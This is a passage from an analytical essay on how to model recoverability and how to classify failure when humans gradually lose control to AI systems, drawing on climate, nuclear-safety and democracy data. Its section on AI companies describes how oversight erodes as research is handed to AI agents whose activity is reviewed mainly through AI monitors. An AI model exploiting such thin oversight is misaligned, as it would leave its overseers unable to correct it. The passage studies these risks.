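Climate researchers have already calculated a point of no return in this way. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) define it as the year after which it is too late to start cutting emissions and still meet a 2100 temperature target with a chosen probability. They built a simple model with random variation that reproduces the range of results from larger climate models. In the model, fossil fuel emissions tend to grow by 1% a year until action starts. The share of renewable energy then rises by a fixed number of percentage points a year.

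The table gives their dates for limiting warming to 2 °C, without technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

| Required probability of success | Share rises 2 points a year | Share rises 5 points a year | Immediate switch to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2040 | 2050 | 2056 |
| 67% | 2035 | 2045 | 2051 |
| 90% | 2026 | 2036 | 2042 |
| 95% | 2022 | 2032 | 2038 |

The dates span 34 years, although they share the same target and climate model. Aengenheyster and colleagues include the immediate switch only as a physical limit, and they call even a rise of two points a year ambitious. With that rise and a 67% requirement, removing large amounts of carbon dioxide late in the century would delay the date from 2035 to 2042. A target of 1.5 °C would bring it forward to 2018.

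The result also depends on which trajectories count as successes. Aengenheyster and colleagues check the temperature only in 2100, a year they acknowledge is arbitrary, so a trajectory can exceed the target earlier and still succeed. If they had ruled out such overshoots, the points of no return would have come sooner.

In this model, delay makes the task larger but does not weaken the people who have to carry it out. A government that starts in 2040 can expand renewable energy as fast as one that starts in 2025.

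### When the rescuers are losing power too

That assumption is much harder to defend for gradual disempowerment, because the voters, workers and officials who would have to restore human influence are the people who are losing it. A model that gives them the same options throughout the decline, as if they were outside it, will overestimate their chances. This is the main objection to computing recoverability for a loss of human control.

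AI companies may already provide an example. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that when companies hand their research over to AI agents, they weaken the oversight they would need to correct those agents. People review only a small part of what the agents do, usually after other AI systems have checked it. At Anthropic, staff manually review about 50 records of agent activity a week, which AI monitors have flagged and other automated tools have filtered and summarized. This could still be enough if the filters pick out the most important cases, but people can correct only the problems they know about, and here they depend on AI systems to find them.

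*AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026) describes a similar loop in a model of automated traffic control. As a city relies more on the system, staff put off intervening manually, and traffic lights become slower to give priority to emergency vehicles. The system also adjusts itself to traffic data that its own decisions have shaped. After long enough, switching the system off does not restore the old conditions. Someone also has to reset the policy, reconfigure the signals and recalibrate the sensors.

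People may also formally keep an option that they cannot use. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organization can have the legal authority and physical access to shut down an AI system but lack a workable alternative to it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) draws the same distinction for individuals, who may have the option of taking back control but not the capacity to do so meaningfully. A modeller who compiled the list of actions from laws and contracts would include many that nobody could carry out.

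Some actions might make the problem worse. Sahoo warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution sets up a formal channel for objections to AI decisions, appears to take the objections seriously, and uses the credibility it gains to delegate still more to AI. But in Sahoo's simulations, a package of measures that includes such channels delays the loss of human capacity. The channels' effect probably depends on whether an objection can change a decision.

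### Letting the options shrink in the model

The mathematics can handle this objection because the set of actions A(x) in the formula for V(x) already depends on the state, as it does in Doyen and De Lara's work. Kittel and colleagues kept the set fixed only to simplify their notation, and note that they could easily extend the method. For example, after the relief valve at Byron stuck, a model would no longer include restarting the closed-loop pump among the actions that could save the core.

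In the five-level example, suppose the stronger actor keeps its full strength only at level 3. At levels 2 and 1, it has lost so much support that its efforts succeed no more often than the weaker actor's. The chances of recovery are then as follows.

| Starting level | Full strength at every level | Full strength only at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 86% |
| 2 | 50% | 28% |
| 1 | 10% | 3% |

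The chance of recovery barely changes from level 3, but it falls by almost half from level 2. A modeller who assumed a fixed list of actions might therefore estimate the value of early action fairly well but badly misjudge the value of late action. With a 50% requirement, the point of no return moves from year 30 to year 20.

The level of control may not be enough to determine which actions are available. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a theoretical paper about what makes something an agent, also includes a reserve in each state. An action is available only if the reserve holds at least as much as the action would use. In a model of disempowerment, the reserve could represent money, expertise or organized public support.

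Suppose a strong effort costs two units, a weak one costs one, and nothing refills the reserve. Once it is empty, control declines to zero. From level 2, the best plans give these results:

- With two units, the actor makes two weak efforts and recovers with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%.
- With three units, it makes a strong effort and then a weak one, for a chance of 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The reverse order gives only 24%.
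- With four units, it makes two strong efforts, for a chance of 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

All three societies have the same level of control today, so an index of current influence would not distinguish between them.

Reserves can also grow. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures could make it easier to interrupt an AI system. In the model, such measures would make some actions easier and keep them available for longer. New AI tools could also add actions, such as by helping citizens check what their government is doing. The set of actions does not have to shrink as AI spreads, so a modeller would need evidence about both the actions lost and those gained.

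That evidence is the weak point of the reply. Engineers can test whether a pump can inject water at a given pressure, but nobody has measured how much a country's chance of reversing a decision falls when, say, its government becomes less dependent on income tax. The formula can compute recoverability from such numbers, but the modeller has to supply them.

### Coordination, will and which humans count

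The formula also assumes that somebody chooses and carries out the best available action. If the loss of influence spans a whole society, that action would usually require many people to cooperate. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the leaders of the largest AI laboratories said publicly in September 2026 that AI capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A model that treated the laboratories as a single actor would let them slow down together without representing the cooperation this would require.

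Suppose each effort by the stronger actor in the five-level example requires three governments, and each government independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to take part. All three then agree 51% of the time. If control falls a level whenever any government refuses, the chance of recovery from level 3 drops from 90% to 49%, even though the action works as well as before.

However, recovery may not always require everyone to agree at the start. *Who Can Say No?* examines fifty older accountability mechanisms and finds that almost all of them began with one party adopting one rule without waiting for the others. Having many separate actors can also help. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes humanity's past resilience to having many parts that did not all fail for the same reasons. If three weak actors each have an independent 22% chance of recovering from level 2, and one success is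 enough to rescue the others, their combined chance is 53%. If the same AI systems or competitive pressure would defeat all three at once, it is still 22%.

People may also be able to restore control but be unwilling to accept the losses involved, like the institutions beyond Sahoo's reversibility threshold. A modeller could remove an action that nobody is willing to take, but that would represent a political choice as a physical limit. Keeping the action would make recovery look more likely than it is. A more informative approach would be to report two probabilities, one for an actor who does everything possible and one for an actor who behaves as expected. In the example with three governments, the two probabilities are 90% and 49%, and the gap shows how much people could gain by organizing better.

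To estimate expected behaviour, the modeller has to look at particular people's incentives. *Who Can Say No?* defines control in terms of somebody who can notice serious trouble, object to a decision, shut the system down and undo the result, and who would face consequences for doing nothing. The last condition concerns will, while the others concern ability. An official who could switch off a harmful system but would face no consequences for leaving it on would not meet that last condition.

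Finally, the modeller has to decide whose control the levels measure. Suppose a government regains command of its AI systems and then uses them to police its citizens, who no longer have any influence over it. This counts as a full recovery if the levels measure control by any humans, but as a failure if ordinary citizens must regain their influence. Recoverability would probably be lower from the start under the second definition, because citizens have fewer means of their own than the government does.

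The people who would have to act may also change during a long decline. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that people could lose the ability to set their own goals as well as to achieve them. A generation that grew up with AI systems making most decisions might be able to take back those decisions but see no reason to. The modeller could not determine from V(x) whether those people had chosen their situation or had lost the ability to choose, and would have to make that judgement separately.

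## How should a trajectory be classified when no threshold is sharp?

Recoverability is a probability, so it usually changes by degrees, as retained skill and labour's share of income do. A modeller who has calculated it for every year of a simulated history still has to decide whether that history counts as a failure. There are at least five rules to choose from:

- A fixed cut-off, with tests of how much other cut-offs would change the result.
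- An uncertain threshold, which the model draws at random for each history.
- Graded membership, in which a history can be, say, 40% failed.
- Several end states in order of severity.
- No end state, only the loss added up over time.

An invented example shows how they differ. Human control starts at 1 and falls by a constant amount r each year, where r is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.02. Each history runs for 50 years, so the final level of control is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

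### A fixed cut-off

A history reaches a threshold c within 50 years if r is at least (1 − c)/50. The probability of that is

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − c) / (50 × 0.02) = c.

A threshold of 0.5 therefore gives a failure probability of 50%, a threshold of 0.3 gives 30%, and a threshold of 0.1 gives 10%.

Running more simulations does not narrow this range. Picoco and Rychkov (2024), in *Bridging the gap between Static and Dynamic Probabilistic Assessment*, estimate the probability of an end state as the share of simulated sequences that finish in it. With N sequences and an estimate p, the 95% margin of error is

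± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N).

For 10,000 histories and an estimate of 30%, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, while moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the result by 40 points.

Political scientists face the same difficulty when they study how democracies decline. *Episodes of regime transformation* (Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, 2023) lists 680 periods between 1900 and 2019 in which a country became substantially more or less democratic. By its rules, a democracy broke down in 65 of them. A cut-off of 6 on Polity, an older democracy index, registers only 30 of those breakdowns, although differences in coverage may explain part of the gap.

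A fixed cut-off also fails to identify near misses, as Maerz and colleagues point out. It puts a country that almost lost its democracy and recovered in the same category as one that was never in danger. In the invented example, the middle threshold classifies a history that ends at 0.31 as safe, the same as one that ends at 1.

### When the exact threshold hardly matters

Suppose instead that control falls as before until it reaches 0.6, and then collapses to zero over the following year. A history reaches 0.6 within 50 years if r is at least 0.008, which has a probability of 60%. A threshold of 0.5 now gives a failure probability of about 60%, and a threshold of 0.1 gives about 59%. The results differ only because a few histories are still collapsing when the simulation ends.

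The effect of moving a threshold follows from a simple count:

P(failure at 0.5) − P(failure at 0.1) = the share of histories whose lowest level is above 0.1 but no higher than 0.5.

That share is 40% in the steady decline and about half a percent in the collapse. A conventional cut-off does no harm when the system crosses the disputed range quickly, but it determines the classification when the system stays there for a long time. Even the fastest trajectory in the steady decline spends 20 years between 0.5 and 0.1, compared with eight months in the collapse.

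A modeller can count how many histories fall in the disputed range before anyone debates where the threshold belongs. If hardly any do, the choice of threshold within that range affects few classifications and is not worth debating.

However, the collapse has to begin above the disputed range. If it began at 0.3 instead of 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 would give 50% and a threshold of 0.1 would give 29%, because many histories would still be drifting down from 0.5 to 0.3 in year 50.

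### Drawing the threshold at random

When analysts don't know where a threshold lies, they can give it a probability distribution. The NRC did this in the *Compendium* for an accident at Byron in which the steam generators lose both their main and backup water supplies, so operators have to rely on emergency pumps and the relief valves. NRC staff and their contractor simulated the accident 100 times with one relief valve available and 100 times with two. They varied eight inputs, including the reactor's initial power, the size of the valve openings and how quickly the operators acted.

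For each run, they also drew a damage threshold from a triangular distribution between 1,800 °F and 2,600 °F, with its peak at 2,200 °F. They counted the core as damaged if its hottest cladding exceeded that threshold. A core whose hottest cladding reached 2,000 °F would have a 12.5% chance of counting as damaged, one that reached 2,200 °F a 50% chance, and one that reached 2,400 °F an 87.5% chance.

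The probability of core damage was 0.57 with one valve and 0.15 with two. The staff repeated the count with fixed thresholds and found that the uncertain threshold made no difference. The table also includes an earlier study of a similar plant by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, which used a different simulation program. Each entry is the number of damaged cores in 100 runs.

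| Study | Relief valves | Random threshold | 1,800 °F | 2,200 °F | 2,600 °F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | One | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| NRC | Two | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| EPRI | One | 61 | 63 | 61 | 60 |
| EPRI | Two | 22 | 26 | 22 | 19 |

In the NRC's runs, the cladding either stayed well below the disputed temperature range or went far above it. Most undamaged cores peaked between 570 and 590 kelvin (roughly 570 to 600 °F), and none went above about 1,630 °F. Every damaged core reached 2,800 kelvin (about 4,580 °F), at which the program reclassifies the cladding as debris. The reactor's power at the start of the accident had by far the greatest influence on the outcome, so knowing the damage temperature more precisely would have added almost nothing.

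In EPRI's runs with two valves, seven cores out of 100 peaked between 1,800 and 2,600 °F, so the estimated probability ranges from 19% to 26% depending on the threshold. The programs differed and the plants differed slightly, so the comparison does not show which difference brought the cores into the disputed range. It does show that the exact threshold may be unimportant in one model but matter in another model of nearly the same accident.

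In the steady decline of human control, a threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 gives a failure probability of 30%, which is the average across all fixed thresholds in that range. But a threshold known to be exactly 0.3 also gives 30%, so the average alone doesn't show how much of it comes from uncertainty about the threshold and how much from uncertainty about the future. A modeller can make this clear by publishing the range of failure probabilities, 10% to 50%, beside the average.

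### Is there a threshold to find?

Drawing a threshold at random makes sense if a real one exists but nobody knows where it is. For example, under given conditions, a fuel tube will either survive or shatter when cold water returns. Experimenters can narrow the range of possible thresholds by heating and quenching tubes.

Other thresholds are vague, meaning that no fact settles where they lie. Someone might count every hair on a man's head and still not know whether to call him bald, because the meaning of "bald" does not fix a number. Kulveit and colleagues' definition of disempowerment includes the phrase "unable to meaningfully command resources", which seems to be vague in the same way.

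Experts who disagree about whether a simulated history failed may disagree about the facts or about what "failure" means. One test is whether they would still disagree after seeing the whole history, including everything after the horizon. If they would, they are using the word differently. For example, the level of control below which people have less than a 50% chance of recovery is an unknown fact, at least once the experts have settled what counts as recovery. But whether people who keep 40% of their former influence are "disempowered" may have no answer, even for someone who knows exactly how they live.

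A modeller can still put a probability distribution on a vague threshold, but the result then combines uncertainty about what will happen with disagreement about what counts as disempowerment. Suppose ten experts each name the level at which they would call a society disempowered, and the model picks one of their answers at random for each history. A result of 30% is then the chance that a randomly chosen expert would call the society in a randomly chosen history disempowered. Research on society might reduce the uncertainty about the histories, but it would not make the experts agree on a definition.

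The reactor study based one end of its temperature range on a physical event and the other on a convention. Its analysts tied the top to the shift to rapid oxidation, although their list of thirteen criteria puts that shift higher, at 2,876 °F. They tied the bottom to a success criterion common in PRA. The spread therefore reflects both gaps in knowledge about fuel and different habits among analysts.

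### Degrees of failure

Classifying a trajectory by degree avoids treating a vague boundary as sharp. Conventional reliability theory assumes that a system has either failed or not, and that probability describes how it behaves. Cai, Wen and Zhang separate these two assumptions in *Fuzzy variables as a basis for a theory of fuzzy reliability*. Their *Fuzzy states as a basis for a theory of fuzzy reliability* drops only the first. It keeps probability for what will happen and uses degrees for how far the system has failed.

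A membership function assigns each state its degree, a number between 0 (not in the category) and 1 (fully in it). *Reliability Modeling and Analysis of Communication Networks* (2016) recommends this approach for systems that keep partially working as their performance declines. *A profust reliability based approach to prognostics and health management* uses it to track gradual wear in equipment.

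An ordinary failure probability is the average of an indicator that equals 1 for every failed history and 0 for every other. Hu, Lu and Lei (2019), in *Time-dependent reliability analysis model under fuzzy state and its safety lifetime model*, start from this indicator to extend graded failure to systems that change over time. In the simplest version, the modeller replaces the indicator with a membership function μ. For human control, one could choose

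μ(x) = 1 if x is at most 0.1,

μ(x) = (0.5 − x) / 0.4 if x is between 0.1 and 0.5,

μ(x) = 0 if x is at least 0.5.

In the steady decline, 10% of histories end with a membership of 1 and another 40% have an average membership of 0.5. The overall average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3.

This matches the result for the random threshold because, for every level x, μ(x) equals the probability that a threshold drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 0.5 lies above x. With the random threshold, however, 0.3 is the chance of having crossed the threshold, while here it is an average degree of failure that doesn't depend on crossing one.

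The same average degree of membership can describe very different futures. It would be 0.3 if every history ended with control at 0.38, but also if 30% of histories ended with no control and the rest kept full control. Most people would want to know which of these they were facing, so a modeller who uses degrees of membership should publish their distribution.

Graded membership also requires several debatable choices instead of one. The modeler has to decide that failure begins at 0.5, is complete at 0.1, and increases evenly in between. If control can recover, the modeler also has to decide whether to score a trajectory by its highest failure membership or its final one. A society whose control fell to 0.1 and returned to 1 would score 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

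In *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025), "fuzzy" describes probabilities that analysts do not know precisely, rather than degrees of failure. In one example, a system fails when part a fails together with part b or part c. Part b fails with probability 0.1 and part c with probability 0.4. The analyst considers a failure probability of 0.8 for part a fully plausible and 0.5 plausible to degree 0.7. The system's failure probability is then 0.368 with plausibility 1, or 0.23 with plausibility 0.7. The system itself either works or fails, so this method would not help with a vague boundary.

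### Several end states in order

A modeller can also use several sharp boundaries. With boundaries at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, half the histories in the steady decline end in the best category, 20% in each of the two middle categories and 10% in the worst. These percentages contain all the information in the results for the separate cut-offs, and readers who care about different degrees of loss can find the number they need.

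The categories do not have to depend only on the final level. Maerz and colleagues sort declining democracies partly by the path they take:

- Breakdown: the country falls below the minimum for a democracy, and the fall is confirmed by later events.
- Pre-empted breakdown: it falls below the minimum but returns before anything confirms the fall.
- Diminished democracy: it stays above the minimum but settles at a lower level.
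- Averted regression: it stays above the minimum and regains much of what it lost.

Of the 84 substantial declines in democracies with a known outcome, 65 ended in breakdown, 5 in pre-empted breakdown and 14 in averted regression. In this record, countries either recovered or lost their democratic status, and none settled halfway as a diminished democracy. A yes-or-no measure of breakdown would have shown only the 65 and left out the near misses, which might explain how countries avoid breakdown.

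Each additional boundary needs its own justification, though, and people who use the results may merge the categories again. Lee, Gwak and colleagues (2024) give an example from nuclear engineering in *Development of Post-processing Method for Extracting Success Criteria in Dynamic Event Tree*. They simulated 100 versions of a pipe break in a hypothetical reactor and grouped similar sequences. When two of the three low-pressure pumps worked, the outcome still depended on the tanks that supply emergency water, so the groups did not fit a conventional event tree with two branches at each fork. To make them fit, the researchers applied a margin of 100 °C to the cladding temperature of one group and merged it with its neighbour. They acknowledge that the margin still needs to be justified.

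Clustering, in which a computer groups similar histories, is another way to find categories. Picoco and Rychkov mention earlier work that used it to separate safe, nearly failed and failed simulations. Clustering can reveal natural gaps between groups, such as the gap between the cold and melted cores at Byron. A steady decline has no such gap, so the computer would have to draw boundaries through a continuous spread of histories.

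### Adding up the loss

The last rule has no end state. The modeller measures how far control is below its starting level in each year and adds up the shortfalls:

L = the sum, over all years, of (1 − X(t)).

A society that loses all control for ten years has L = 10. In the steady decline, L over 50 years is 1,250 × r, which averages 12.5, equivalent to losing all control for 12.5 years. In the version that collapses at 0.6, the average is about 17.

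When trajectories are scored by their cumulative loss, L, a tiny change in one variable does not move a trajectory from safe to failed. Losses add more to L the earlier and more severe they are, and a society that recovers stops adding to its total. Modelers can also use L to compare policies, because a policy that delays the decline by five years lowers L even if it does not prevent any threshold from being crossed.

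The total's main drawback is that it does not distinguish a permanent loss from a temporary or partial one. L = 10 both for a society that keeps 80% of its control for 50 years and for one that keeps all of its control for 40 years and then has none for the last 10. But only the second society reaches the horizon with no control, and it may never regain any.

The sum also treats equal changes as equally bad wherever they fall on the scale. Maerz and colleagues criticize the same assumption in studies that look only at changes in a democracy index. They doubt that a change of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 means the same in Saudi Arabia, which scored 0.02 in 2019, as in Denmark, which scored 0.90. The same might well be true of human control. A fall from 0.35 to 0.25 could remove people's last effective veto, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 might do little harm. A modeller could give some losses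 more weight, but would then have to decide again which levels matter.

A decision-maker who wants a probability also has to choose a threshold. In the steady decline, society has a 60% chance of losing more than 10 years of full control and a 40% chance of losing more than 15.

### The same futures under all five rules

The table applies each rule to the steady decline and to the version that collapses at 0.6.

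| Rule | Steady decline | Collapse at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off at 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1 | 50%, 30% or 10% | 60%, 60% or 59% |
| Threshold drawn between 0.1 and 0.5 | 30% | 60% |
| Average membership in "failure" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Four ordered end states, best to worst | 50%, 20%, 20%, 10% | 40%, under 1%, under 1%, 59% |
| Average accumulated loss | 12.5 years | 17 years |

In the collapse, the first four rules give nearly the same result, so a modeller might as well use the simplest. In the steady decline, only the ordered end states and the set of fixed cut-offs show that many histories finish in the disputed range.

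### Histories still falling at the horizon

Every history in the steady decline is still falling in year 50, but with a threshold of 0.1, the model counts 90% of them as safe. Running the model for 100 years would raise the failure probability from 10% to 55%, much as extending the 24-hour mission time of a reactor study can turn successes into failures.

A modeller can put such histories in a separate "unresolved" category. In one Surry simulation in the *Compendium*, the core was still undamaged after 72 hours, and the analysts recorded the time of damage as more than 72 hours instead of calling the core safe. Statisticians call such a record censored, because it gives only a lower limit on the time until the event.

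The unresolved category needs a definition too. With a threshold of 0.3, a history could count as unresolved if control is still above 0.3 in year 50 but would fall to 0.3 within another 20 years at its current rate. Then 30% of histories have failed, 20% are unresolved and 50% count as safe. The failure probability lies between 30%, if all the unresolved histories recover, and 50%, if none do. Under a broader definition, which counts any history still falling as unresolved, the category contains 70% of histories and the range runs from 30% to 100%. That range is too wide to guide many decisions, but a 50-year simulation of a steady decline may not justify a narrower one.

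*Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) dataset* (Edgell, Maerz and colleagues, 2020), the codebook for the democracy data, includes an "Uncertain" outcome for declines still under way when the data end. In 2019, 11 democracies had this outcome, including the United States, where the decline began in 2015, and India, where it began in 2002. Among the declines with a known outcome, 77% ended in breakdown. If the 11 open cases are included, the share could be from 68% to 80%, depending on how they end. India's case also shows that a decline can last 17 years without a clear outcome.

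### How long must control stay low?

An index can dip below a threshold because of a measurement error or a brief crisis. One remedy is to count a failure only if the index stays below the threshold for a minimum time. Edgell and colleagues set this minimum at five years, a typical electoral cycle.

Requiring several low measurements in a row before classifying a trajectory as a failure can greatly reduce false alarms. In an invented example, a society's true level of control stays at 0.35 for 50 years, and the threshold for failure is 0.3. Each year's measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the measured level has a 16% chance of falling below the threshold in any given year. If one low measurement counts as failure, at least one false alarm over the 50 years is almost certain. If failure requires five in a row, the chance of a false alarm drops to about 0.4%.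 This assumes that the errors in different years are independent. If the same measurement fault affected every year, requiring more low measurements would not help.

A minimum time can also miss real failures. In the steady decline with a threshold of 0.3, a five-year rule lowers the failure probability from 30% to 22%, because the simulation ends at year 50, before histories that cross the threshold after year 45 can qualify. The modeller can correct this by running the simulation to year 55 and still counting only crossings that occur by year 50. Edgell and colleagues similarly date confirmed breakdowns to the year the country fell below the line.

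If a recent fall is still unconfirmed, they classify the country as democratic until the end of the data. This is cautious about declaring a breakdown, but the newest breakdowns are the most likely to be missing. The rule could also fail completely for a society that repeatedly spent four years below the threshold and one year above it. Control would be too low 80% of the time, but the model would never record a failure. A measure of accumulated loss would capture this case.

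Edgell and colleagues skip the five-year wait and recognize a breakdown as soon as a country stops holding multiparty elections. They also accept a national election held under autocratic conditions as confirmation. A model of disempowerment could likewise apply a waiting period to ambiguous declines but not to unmistakable events, such as the abolition of citizens' power to remove their government.

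### False alarms and late recognition

How long to wait depends on which mistake costs more. Suppose that a false alarm costs F, perhaps because people give up useful technology for nothing, and that recognizing a real failure late costs S. If p is the probability that a fall below the threshold is real, raising the alarm at once has the lower expected cost when

p × S > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + S).

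People should act once the probability reaches 10% if late recognition is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but should wait until it passes 50% if the two errors are equally bad.

The democracy data give a rough value for p in a related process. Of the 70 declining democracies that fell below the minimum, 65 went on to a confirmed breakdown and 5 recovered first, so p was about 93%. At that rate, waiting for confirmation would be worthwhile only if a false alarm did more than 13 times as much harm as late recognition. There were few recoveries, and human influence over AI may not behave as democracies have, but the data don't suggest that most falls below such a line are harmless dips.

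Late recognition is especially harmful when recoverability falls while people wait for confirmation, because they may confirm the failure only after they have lost the means to reverse it. People monitoring a real society therefore have reason to set an early warning level and act on it before they are sure.

In a simulation, the modeller can record the first crossing as provisional, record any later confirmation separately, and continue the run whether or not the crossing is confirmed. Maerz and colleagues' dataset works similarly. It records a democratic breakdown in Turkey after the military coup of 1980, a return to democracy a few years later, and a new decline from 2007. A model that stopped at the first breakdown would have classified Turkey's loss of democracy in 1980 as permanent and missed both the recovery and the later decline.
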